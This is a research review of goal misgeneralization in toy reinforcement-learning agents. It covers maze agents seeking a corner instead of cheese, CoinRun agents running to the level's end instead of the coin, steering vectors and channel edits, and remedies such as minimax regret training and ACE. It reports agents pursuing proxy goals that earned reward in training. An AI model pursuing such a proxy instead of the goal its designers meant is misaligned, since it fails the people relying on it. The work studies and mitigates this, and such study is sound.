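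Researchers have so far looked more for the cheese than for the corner in the network's activations. Mini and colleagues found channel 55 by looking through the channels that the cheese vector changed, and then looked for others like it. Cheese is also easy to look for, because a researcher can move it to any free square and see which activations move with it. The corner is only the free square furthest up and to the right, with no colour or shape of its own. Moving it means redrawing walls, which changes many other activations too.

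Failing to see a channel for the corner is weak evidence that there isn't one. Trim and Grayston looked through a layer in the same large block as the cheese channels and saw no channel that responded only to the cheese. Several channels were active near the top-right corner, but the mouse was there too, so they took these channels to be tracking the mouse. In the network's first layer, they found that each of the maze's outer walls had its own pattern of activation, different from those of the inner walls. Later layers could use these patterns to locate the maze's edges, though Trim and Grayston point out that the patterns may just be a side effect of convolution.

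### Where the mouse goes by default

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and measured how readily the unmodified mouse takes the direct path to each square. The normalized path probability fell with a square's distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner. Their false cheese signals also worked less well for squares far from this route.

The two results may have a common cause. The mazes have no loops, so once the mouse leaves the route, it has to keep moving away from the corner until it reaches the target. Suppose each step along the route has a probability of 0.9 and each step away from it a probability of 0.5. A path with 10 steps of each kind then has a normalized probability of about 0.67, compared with about 0.58 for a path with 10 steps along the route and 30 away from it. A constant pull towards the corner would therefore make edits less effective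 the further the target is from the route. But the same decline would appear if later layers gave less weight to cheese signals far from the corner.

Trim and Grayston mapped which pixels most affected the network's output. In a maze with cheese at the bottom left, the mouse moved right with a probability of 69%. The map highlighted the mouse's surroundings and a broad area at the top right, but the cheese only slightly. They wondered whether the network treats both the cheese and the top-right area as goals and compares how many steps away they are. Such maps are weak evidence on their own, but a broad area would fit the region where the cheese appeared during this mouse's training.

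### The top-right vector

The most direct evidence comes from a steering vector for the corner. Turner made it from two mazes that differed only in how far the mouse could go towards the top right. In one of them, Turner opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of the grid. The mouse was at the start in both, and the cheese was in the same place. The top-right vector is

u = A(maze with the path open) − A(original maze)

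where A stands for the activations at the layer with the cheese channels. (One formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues reverses the order and leaves the cheese out of one maze, but their appendix gives the order shown here.) The idea came from Peli, who had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more often when the last square it can reach there is closer to the extreme corner.

Adding the vector u at every step makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that it strongly raised the probability of turning towards the corner at the decision square. In mazes where the unmodified mouse settles in a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the corner, adding the vector makes it go all the way up. The vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes. In one maze, adding half the vector had only a minor effect, and adding 20 times the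 vector made the mouse's moves incoherent.

Subtracting the vector u has almost no effect, and Turner had no explanation for this. If adding u raised the corner's attraction and subtracting it lowered that attraction, subtracting it should send the mouse to the cheese more often.

When Mini and colleagues added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. They were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere with each other, though they show this only in examples and say it holds sometimes. The result suggests that researchers can separately change the layer's information about the cheese and about the top right, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate goal for each.

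### A priority or a path

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the top-right corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. A reader of Turner's post proposed instead that the vector changes how the network represents the maze. The two mazes differ in whether a path is open, so adding the difference could make later layers respond as though a closed path were open.

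The reader's explanation would account for the failed subtraction, because in a maze where the path is already closed, subtracting the vector removes a path that isn't there. Adding the cheese vector may fail for a similar reason. But in the n = 6 network, Turner found a maze where adding it made the mouse seek the cheese more.

Applying a vector from one maze in another gives some further evidence about what the vector does. In one case, it drew the mouse to the second maze's corner. But a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. A small maze's corner lies closer to the middle of the picture, so its vector would mark an open path there. A general priority for the corner should have sent the mouse to the larger maze's own corner. In a third case, the mouse seemed to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner, which looks more like a push in particular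 directions.

These are single mazes that Turner chose to illustrate what can happen. Turner picked the layer by trying the cheese vector at every layer and keeping the one that gave interesting results, then used the same layer for the top-right vector. Another layer, which nobody has tested with this vector, could contain a clearer signal for the corner.

### Direction channels near the output

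In 2023, a researcher found direction channels in the last convolutional layer, beginning with two mazes that differed by a single wall square. The path to the cheese started upwards in one maze and to the right in the other. A part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't be responsible for the change in direction, but channel 121's activations differed greatly between them.

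The researcher rotated the mazes to get eight in total and summed channel 121's activations over its whole grid. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. High values appeared only around the mouse. The channel therefore seems to carry information about the next move rather than mark a destination the way channel 55 does.

In 25 × 25 mazes, a sum above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up if the cheese was in the training region, but often didn't if the cheese was outside it. At decision squares with a sum above 30, the mouse's most likely move was still up in about 95% of mazes with cheese outside the region, and that move usually led away from the cheese.

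Channel 73 behaves in the same way for moves to the right. When the channel's sum was above 30 at a decision square, the mazes divided as follows:

| Position of the cheese | Right leads to cheese, mouse goes right | Right leads to corner, mouse goes right | Right leads to corner, mouse goes another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Outside the training region | 33% | 65% | 2% |

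The mouse went right in 98% of the mazes in both rows, but the share of mazes with the cheese to the right fell from 98% to 33%. The later layers seem to respond to a high value in channel 73 in much the same way wherever the cheese is, so much of the error is already present when the signal reaches them. The channel doesn't decide the move alone, since in the other 2% of mazes in the first row it favoured the corner and the mouse didn't go that way.

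The researcher acknowledges that the comparison exaggerates the effect of moving the cheese. The decision square is usually close to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, but it can be far from both when the cheese is elsewhere, and the researcher didn't control for this. The 33% comes only from the largest mazes where one channel was unusually active, so it isn't the overall rate at which the mouse chooses cheese.

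Channel 121 does fit the mouse's behavior more generally. The further the cheese is from the corner, the less often a high value in channel 121 points along the path to it, and the less likely the mouse is to reach the cheese.

### Removing the push upwards

To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, the researcher set the channel to zero and ran the mouse in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese.

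| | Edited mouse finds cheese | Edited mouse doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Original mouse finds cheese** | 36.6% | 3.5% |
| **Original mouse doesn't** | 15.7% | 42.2% |

The edit raised the success rate from about 40% to 52%. The mouse reached the cheese in 157 mazes where it had failed before, and failed in 35 where it had succeeded. Chance alone would rarely produce such an imbalance, so the channel has a causal effect on the mouse's moves.

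The edit may not have weakened a goal of reaching the corner, though, because any change that made the mouse go up less often would help it find cheese at the bottom right. Putting the cheese at the top left would help test this. If channel 121 simply favours going up, zeroing it should make the mouse find the cheese less often. If it specifically favours the top-right corner, zeroing it should make the mouse find the cheese more often, at least in mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate early.

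In 42.2% of the mazes, neither mouse found the cheese, so the edit leaves much of the tendency to go to the corner intact. Other channels probably contribute to this tendency. The researcher labelled the ten channels that differed most between the original pair of mazes. Three of them favour a single direction other than up or right, and others favour two directions, such as "up or left". Only the labels for channels 121 and 73 have support from large sets of random mazes. When the researcher set 16 channels to zero at once, many of the mouse's moves changed, but in that maze it would still have gone to the cheese. Some of these channels never come near zero in ordinary play, so this edit put the network in a very unnatural state.

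The maze generator may also have made direction channels more likely to form. In these mazes, the mouse can turn only on squares where both coordinates are even, and on the squares in between it can move only vertically or only horizontally. The researcher suspects that a less regular maze might not produce a channel with such a clear meaning.

A direction channel also doesn't show how the network chooses between cheese and corner. If an earlier layer selected the corner, and the corner was to the right, channel 73 would be high because of that selection, and editing it would still change the move. The same results would appear if no part of the network selected a destination and channel 73 were one of many separate influences on the next move.

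### One set of channels for several targets

The maze network has channels specific to the cheese. The agent trained on Heist, which collects a blue, a green and a red key before reaching a gem, instead uses the same channels for all four objects. Researchers ran it in a T-shaped maze and, at every step, gave the network four versions of the image, each with a different object at the end of one arm. The same channels responded in all four versions, but at different levels. Their average activations rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

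The researchers then tried to split these activations into more specific features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. They didn't find separate features for each object, so the sharing seems to be real and not just a result of looking at whole channels.

If the activation level helps determine the target, shifting it should change where the agent goes. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without any edit, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it collected the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it collected the red key first 52% of the time. Each edit changed every activation in the layer by the same amount, so it contained no information about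 where any key was.

The agent changed its target and still navigated well, even though nobody had edited a "green key goal", which is a reason for caution about steering in general. The researchers think the positive shift imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. They don't know why a negative shift favours the red key. In an earlier layer, a small positive shift favoured it instead.

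The researchers found a better explanation in the network's natural activations. Strongly negative values covered parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. When the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms and set a region's activations to zero in just 13 of the layer's 32 channels, the agent avoided that region whichever object was there.

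A similar mechanism could explain why the agent goes to the top-right corner even if no channel is dedicated to the corner. If some layer of the maze network gave high values to regions worth visiting, the corner could have a high value even when the cheese is elsewhere. The 11 cheese channels probably don't contain all of these values, because channel 55 is mostly negative away from the cheese. The values for the corner would have to be in other channels or closer to the output.

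The comparison is limited because the Heist agent has a much smaller network and must visit its targets in a fixed order, and because most of the results come from one checkpoint of a single training run. Maze has only one kind of object, so a network trained on it doesn't need to distinguish "cheese" from "a place worth visiting" as long as the cheese is the only such place.

### Competing plans in Sokoban

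Competition between routes is better understood in a network that plays Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how this network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. When two segments of a route conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps.

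The researchers also distinguished channels that hold a route from channels that hold only the next move. Editing the next-move channels changed the agent's action in about 99% of cases, compared with 86% for the channels that hold the boxes' routes. But erasing stored information from the route channels lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels, which include the next-move ones. The plan is therefore stored in different channels from the ones that control the next action most reliably. Channels 121 and 73 in the maze network may be more like the next-move channels.

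Nobody has traced such a competition between routes in the maze network, which has no memory and passes each image through its layers only once. Trim and Grayston saw a possible start of one in the second convolutional layer, where activations seemed to label one path leading from the mouse as "right" and another as "up". If such labels spread through the maze, the network could choose a move from the label at the cheese or at the corner. Trim and Grayston call these patterns fuzzy and say they need more investigation.

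Studying an agent in Sokoban also can't show whether it has one goal or several. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent* points out that redirecting the agent to a different goal is infeasible in that game.

### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a motive?

Mini and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their post objected that it may simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's information about where the cheese is. If a researcher moves the spot in channel 55 and the mouse goes there, its goal may not have changed.

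The team replied that the cheese channels feed several different cheese-seeking computations, so they do more than encode the cheese's position. They also said that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole chain of computation that draws the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese. On this view, information about the cheese's location is one part of the motivation, and any motivation examined closely enough will consist of parts that don't look like motives.

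The reader accepted that motivation must be made of simpler operations, but thought the distinction still mattered for control, because in a more capable agent with complicated plans, changing what the agent values might produce the desired behaviour more reliably than changing a belief. The team agreed that editing beliefs probably wouldn't be a practical way to control such an agent, but said they were more interested in how motivation is structured.

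I think the objection is right that the edits are compatible with one unchanging goal. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* describes models that researchers can redirect, without changing their objective, by changing their information about the world. Editing channel 55 to send the mouse somewhere could work the same way. Subtracting the cheese vector is similar, since it mostly hides the cheese from the mouse.

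The reply is right that the maze gives little basis for separating the two, because the mouse uses the cheese's location only to go there. A belief would be easier to recognize in an agent that sometimes seeks an object and sometimes avoids it, because the same information would then lead to opposite moves.

Definitions based on behaviour don't resolve the dispute either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses MacDermott and colleagues' prediction-based definition, which they illustrate with a mouse looking for cheese. We may learn whether the mouse acts as a cheese-seeker by predicting its moves, but not which parts of its network correspond to beliefs or goals.

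### Several goals, one estimate or many rules

Researchers have described the competition between cheese and corner in at least three ways. Mini and colleagues think the network has several goals, and that features of the maze determine how strongly each affects the mouse. This view comes from shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active in particular contexts.

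The mouse's behaviour broadly fits this account, since it seeks cheese in some mazes and passes it by in others. In one maze, it goes to the top-right corner even when it is only three squares from the cheese. But two goals don't explain everything it does, because it sometimes settles at neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues at first treated these cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the mouse's goals are richer than a combination of the two. Counting every new stopping place as another goal would make the account too flexible, because it could then fit anything the mouse does.

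The network might instead make one estimate of how promising each place is, with a bias towards the corner. The reader who thought the top-right vector changes what the network registers also sketched such an estimate:

score = x + y + 10 if the cheese is there

Suppose the mouse goes to the reachable square with the highest score, where a square scores x + y, plus 10 if it holds the cheese, and x and y are its distances from the left and bottom edges. If the corner is at (24, 24), it scores 48. Cheese at (20, 20) scores 50, so the mouse goes to the cheese. Cheese at (10, 20) scores only 40, so the mouse goes to the corner. If walls stop the mouse from getting any higher than (24, 10) on the right, which scores 34, the cheese at (10, 20) becomes the best place until a path to the corner opens. This rule reproduces the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner, and it explains why adding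 the top-right vector could draw the mouse away from the cheese.

The rule fails in other mazes. The mouse sometimes settles in a dead end on the right when it could still reach a higher square, which the rule doesn't predict. The rule also ignores the number of steps to the cheese, which affects the mouse's choice. One can add terms for both, but the maze team suspects that an accurate formula would have to include distance in several complicated ways. They also weakly suspect that the mouse's preferences are inconsistent within a run. They see both suspicions as reasons to prefer a description with several influences, though they call this idea underdeveloped.

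The study of the last convolutional layer suggests that many separate components each push for a direction, and that the final layers add up the pushes. Let C be the total push towards the cheese at a decision square, and K the total push towards the corner. If the mouse considers only these two moves, the probability of turning towards the cheese is

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − K)))

If K is 2 and C is 3.5, the mouse turns towards the cheese about 82% of the time. If the cheese is further from the corner and C falls to 1, that drops to about 27%. Only one term in the sum has changed, though an observer might say that the mouse had switched goals.

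This account explains the dead ends well, because a mouse pushed up and to the right may get stuck where the only way out is down or left. But the rules can't be as simple as "go up" and "go right". When Trim and Grayston drew a maze in which the way to the corner led left, the mouse went left. The mouse can also follow a false cheese signal along a path with many turns. So something earlier in the network must combine the layout of the walls with a destination to compute the direction at each square.

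The accounts also overlap. A commenter on the last-layer study thought that components that activate in certain contexts and compete to determine the next action were basically what shard theory describes, and the researcher agreed. Every policy of this kind has to convert its activations into action scores in its last layer, so finding a sum there doesn't rule out goals or an estimate of places in earlier layers.

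*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports that closeness to the cheese has the most influence in later layers, particularly the fully connected layer before the value output. In the maze network, the policy output uses the same layer. This fits the idea that context affects the choice late in the network. But closeness to the cheese would also matter if the network made a single estimate or added up separate pushes toward the corner and the cheese, so the result doesn't rule out either explanation.

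### An experiment to separate the accounts

To separate the accounts, researchers could start with pairs of mazes that differ only around the top right, as Turner did. At each layer in turn, they would copy activations from one maze into the other, without rescaling them, until they found a change that stopped the mouse from going to the corner when there was no cheese. They would then keep that change in place and put cheese in the corner.

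They would then test the same edit with cheese in the corner, and in mazes where the mouse must move in the same direction to reach cheese elsewhere. If the mouse still goes to cheese in the corner, the cheese and the corner have separate influences at that layer, as the account with several goals predicts. If it avoids the corner even with cheese there, but moves normally in that direction to reach other places, the layer probably contains one estimate of how promising each place is. If it moves less in that direction wherever it leads, the layer contains direction signals.

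A partial effect would be harder to interpret. Whether the mouse pursues the cheese already depends on how close the cheese is to the corner, so removing information about the corner might weaken cheese-seeking even if the corner and the cheese were separate goals. Testing cheese at several distances from the corner would help detect this.

Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Zeroing channel 121 seems to weaken a direction signal in the last convolutional layer. Subtracting the cheese vector halfway through the network removes most of the cheese's influence, and the mouse can still go to the corner. Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't remove the corner's influence, so an edit that removes it and leaves the cheese's influence intact is still missing.

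## Why training favours the place over the object

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end earn the same reward and take much the same actions. The reward therefore doesn't push PPO towards either agent, however long training continues. The network's architecture, the learning algorithm and chance determine which one training produces. A learner's inductive bias is its systematic tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the training equally well.

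Shah and colleagues show that the problem also occurs without neural networks. They describe a program that learns to book flights from a user's past choices by weighting cost, number of stops and flying at night. The user dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain the past choices equally well, because the user always chose non-stop flights. A program that settles on those weights will book expensive night flights.

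Pursuing the place and pursuing the object earn the same reward in training, which explains how an agent could end up pursuing the place, but not why it regularly does. If chance alone decided, some training runs would produce agents that pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization with several random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, so the learner is probably biased towards the place.

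### Simple features, simple actions and frequent feedback

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might be easier because it depends on features that are simpler or that the network favours for some other reason. It might also be denser, meaning that the agent gets feedback about it more often. They didn't test these two explanations separately.

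*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, gives one reason to expect training to produce simple goals. A simple goal fixes only a few of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one corresponds to a surface, and a goal that fixes two corresponds to a line. A search that changes the parameters in small steps is more likely to reach the surface than the line.

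The post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and the first is clearly simpler. But the intended goal was just to pick up the coin, and it isn't obvious that this takes more parameters than going to the end. The writers call their argument a guess and ran no experiments. One commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns behaviours matters more than how simple the behaviours are.

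Simplicity is a poor explanation for the mouse's behaviour in the maze if "simple" means easy to see. The cheese is much easier to detect than the corner, which has no colour of its own, so a bias towards whatever is easiest to see should have produced a mouse that goes to the cheese.

A better candidate explanation is that reaching the usual place takes simpler actions. An agent can reach the end of a CoinRun level by holding right and jumping at obstacles, and Langosco and colleagues think that "move right" was easier to learn than going to the coin. The agent that walked through the end wall fits this explanation. In the maze, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner only has to find the way to one square in each maze. To pursue cheese anywhere, it would have to be able to find the way to any square, which its training never requires.

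These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. A better test would use CoinRun levels that double back, so that agents couldn't reach the end just by running right. If agents trained on those levels pursued the coin more often, the simplicity of running right would be a likely reason that the original agents went to the end of the level instead of the coin.

The evidence for denser feedback comes from a different game, Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from Heist. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only chests give a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

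Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it comes across them more often than it gets a reward. But the agent also needed keys to open chests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Frequency also can't explain much about CoinRun and Maze, because an agent reaches the end of a level or the corner of a maze once per episode, exactly as often as it reaches the coin or the cheese.

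### How much variety breaks the tie

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, goal misgeneralization became much less common, and it fell further as they raised the percentage. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end still hits more than half of randomly placed coins, so at 2% it missed the reward in only about 1% of the training levels.

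Shah and colleagues widened the coin's range in training to the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. The training levels therefore don't have to include every position the coin will have in the test.

The maze agents kept their preference for the corner much longer. Langosco and colleagues trained them with the cheese placed in regions of sizes 1 to 16. The agents did better as the region grew, but they still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

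The corner was still a very good guide to most of the route. When the cheese is a few squares from the corner, nearly all of the mouse's moves are the same whichever it is heading for, and visiting the corner first reduces the discounted reward only slightly. Training therefore puts a lot of pressure on the mouse to find cheese once it is near the corner, but very little on what it does before that.

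It is less clear why a narrow range of positions was enough in CoinRun. The agent's limited view may have helped, because a coin a few steps ahead looks much the same near the end of a level as in the middle. In Maze, the mouse sees the whole level, so cheese at the bottom left makes a picture unlike any it saw in training. The agents themselves also differed, since the one Shah and colleagues trained had a memory and used another learning algorithm.

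Misgeneralization can also happen when training contains evidence against the proxy. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. During training it had eaten some apples and had never earned a point for a shield, so it had enough information to learn that only apples earned points. But always preferring shields lowered its score very little over 25 steps. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

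### A loss too small to correct

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this idea into a theorem. Let V(π; θ) be the average discounted return that a policy π earns in a level θ under the true reward. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises the proxy return also maximises the true return. It is C-distinguishing if at least one such policy earns a true return more than C below the maximum. In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In testing, the C-distinguishing share is a larger value, β.

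Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over the training levels. In practice it doesn't find the exact maximum, so the theorem assumes only that it finds some policy within ε of it. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no greater than ε, then at least one policy has all three of these properties:

- Its average return in training is within ε of the best possible.
- It pursues the proxy as well as possible in the test.
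- Its average return in the test falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

The proof is short. Take a mouse that always goes to the corner, and suppose that the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the training levels. In the other 99%, the mouse does as well as any policy could. In the 1%, it can lose at most the whole return, which is 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

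If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the maximum, it can produce this mouse. In a test where the cheese is always somewhere else, β is 1 and the mouse loses more than C on average, which can be nearly all the available reward.

The theorem shows that training could end with a corner-seeker, but not that it will. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has no loss, so it is also within 0.01 of the maximum. The researchers say they are describing what is possible, not modelling inductive bias. Something else, such as simpler actions, has to make the mouse a corner-seeker first. The theorem then explains why training might leave it that way.

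Longer training may not correct the mouse, even with the cheese away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that goes to the corner and never finds the cheese gets zero reward in those levels. The critic learns to predict zero reward there, the advantages shrink towards zero, and PPO has no success to reinforce until the mouse happens to run into the cheese. In CoinRun, the agent hits many of the moved coins by accident and misses others, so PPO can learn from the difference. This may be one reason why so few altered levels were enough in that game.

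### Choosing levels by regret

The paper's proposed remedy is to change how training selects levels. A policy's regret in a level is the return it could have earned there minus the return it did earn:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on whatever mixture of levels is worst for it:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

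where Λ is a mixture of levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret over that mixture. One can picture an adversary that selects the levels. Against the mouse that goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese somewhere else, and the mouse's regret would rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. Training can't overlook a loss of that size.

The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low return. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy earns zero, so an adversary looking for low returns could fill the training with such levels, from which the mouse would learn nothing. An adversary looking for high regret ignores these levels because their regret is zero, since no policy could have done better.

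A second theorem guarantees that this works in the ideal case. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns a return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, including the test. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun, because there may be no single policy that is optimal in every level.

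To test the method, the researchers built new mazes of 13 × 13 squares in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. The agent received three grids marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese, rather than a picture. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels with two kinds of regret-based training. One stores and replays levels with high estimated regret, and the other also makes small edits to them. In the main experiments, these edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting square but not the cheese's position.

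With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. With every regret-based method, it went to the cheese when only 1% were distinguishing, and some methods worked at even lower shares. As the theory predicts, these methods worked by training the agent on distinguishing levels much more often.

The researchers also tried a maze in which the proxy was an object. The cheese normally lay on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two were apart. Ordinary training needed only about 1% distinguishing levels here, compared with about 10% when the proxy was the corner. It seems that a place can be harder to unlearn than an object. The reason may again be the route. If the cheese and dish appear together in different parts of the maze, the mouse has to learn to reach every part, and later it only has to change which object it follows.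 A mouse that has only ever gone to one corner also has to learn to find its way elsewhere. But the two games differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't test this explanation.

Regret-based training loses some of its advantage when distinguishing levels are extremely rare, because the adversary can't replay levels it never comes across. If there are none, the method fails unless the edits can create them. When edits could move the cheese, the mouse learned to pursue it even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. But this requires someone to have thought of moving the cheese, or at least to have included its position among the things the edits can change.

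Regret is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the best possible return. The researchers' practical estimate of that return was the highest the agent had ever earned in the level. If the agent has never found the cheese there, the estimate is zero, so the level looks impossible. They also tried an exact calculation based on the shortest path to the cheese. With exact regret, the method that edits levels worked well in all three of their games at every share above zero. With the practical estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in their version of Keys and Chests.

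The method also requires that the reward be correct in the unusual levels and that the agent be able to train in them. Both conditions are easy to meet in a small simulated maze, but would be harder to meet for a system whose designers can't simulate the situations it will face or aren't sure what it should do in them.

### What the agent learns first

Brown and Young offer some support for the commenter who thought that the order of learning matters. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in 8 × 8 mazes. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

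The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so they could also estimate how much each agent valued a colour or a shape.

Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Earlier learning could also inhibit new preferences. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

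Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum until it reaches a fixed target. If both features are equally easy to learn, each one changes by

(T − V) / 2

where T is the target and V is the object's value at the start of the stage. Suppose T is 1 and all values start at zero. After training on the red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.5. The red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so only 0.5 is missing. Red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25. If the agent had trained only on the red cross, cross would be worth 0.5.

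If places work in the same way, this could explain much of the preference for the corner. Early in training, a mouse that tends to go up and right finds the cheese more often than one that wanders. Once that habit reliably brings the mouse to the cheese, also learning to pursue the cheese itself adds little reward. This resembles blocking and overshadowing, two effects found in animals that learn from several signals at once.

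But Brown and Young tested only colours and shapes. Their agents had to find objects in random squares, so no place could serve as a proxy for the reward. They also used one architecture and trained each agent with a single random seed. The order of the stages seems to matter less than the examples suggest. On a larger set of 298 agents, a version of the model that treated both stages as simultaneous had an average prediction error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model. A version that ignored the first stage had an error of 0.204. So an agent's earlier training matters a lot, but the model can usually predict its effect without information about which stage came first.

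### Colour in one maze and shape in another

Even for objects, researchers haven't found one bias that holds in every experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, so it seemed to rely more on colour than shape. In Brown and Young's experiments, however, shape generally had more influence than colour.

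*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* investigates the preference for the yellow gem in more than 1,000 agents. Shrinking the game's picture to 64 × 64 pixels made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time, which could have favoured the gem for reasons unrelated to colour. The researchers built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares where the objects were always visible, and most of the agents still preferred the gem to the red line.

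The network receives an image as three grids, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, so the apparent preference for colour over shape had depended on which colour they tested.

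Which grid an agent relies on depends largely on chance. Agents that differed only in their random seed split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line on a black background. Their preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of grid explains much of that behaviour but not all of it. Out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

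The preference for shape isn't uniform either. One of Brown and Young's agents trained on a red cross and mostly pursued crosses, while another trained on a red diamond and mostly pursued red objects. Crosses strongly influenced what the agents pursued, and diamonds influenced it less than red did. The two sets of experiments also used different networks, colours and image sizes. The preference depends on the particular objects and on how the image presents them, so it would be a mistake to say that such networks are biased towards colour or shape in general.

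Agents have gone to the right-hand end of CoinRun levels in several teams' experiments and with many random seeds, so this bias is much more reliable than the choice between red and green. But it may come from something specific to the game, such as how easy it is to run right, and a network might not prefer a place to an object in a different game.

### Asking which reward was meant

An alternative to changing the training levels is to have the agent work out several possible goals and ask a person which is right. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method of the company Aligned AI. The results come from the method's developers.

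The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two possible reward functions. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end, and the other for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each function and choose the one that rewarded the coin, a choice that takes one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward.

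The developers report that the ACE agent then got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, versus 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that skipped the question and maximized the average of the two functions got the coin in 65.42%. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, so at least some of the improvement comes from pursuing the coin.

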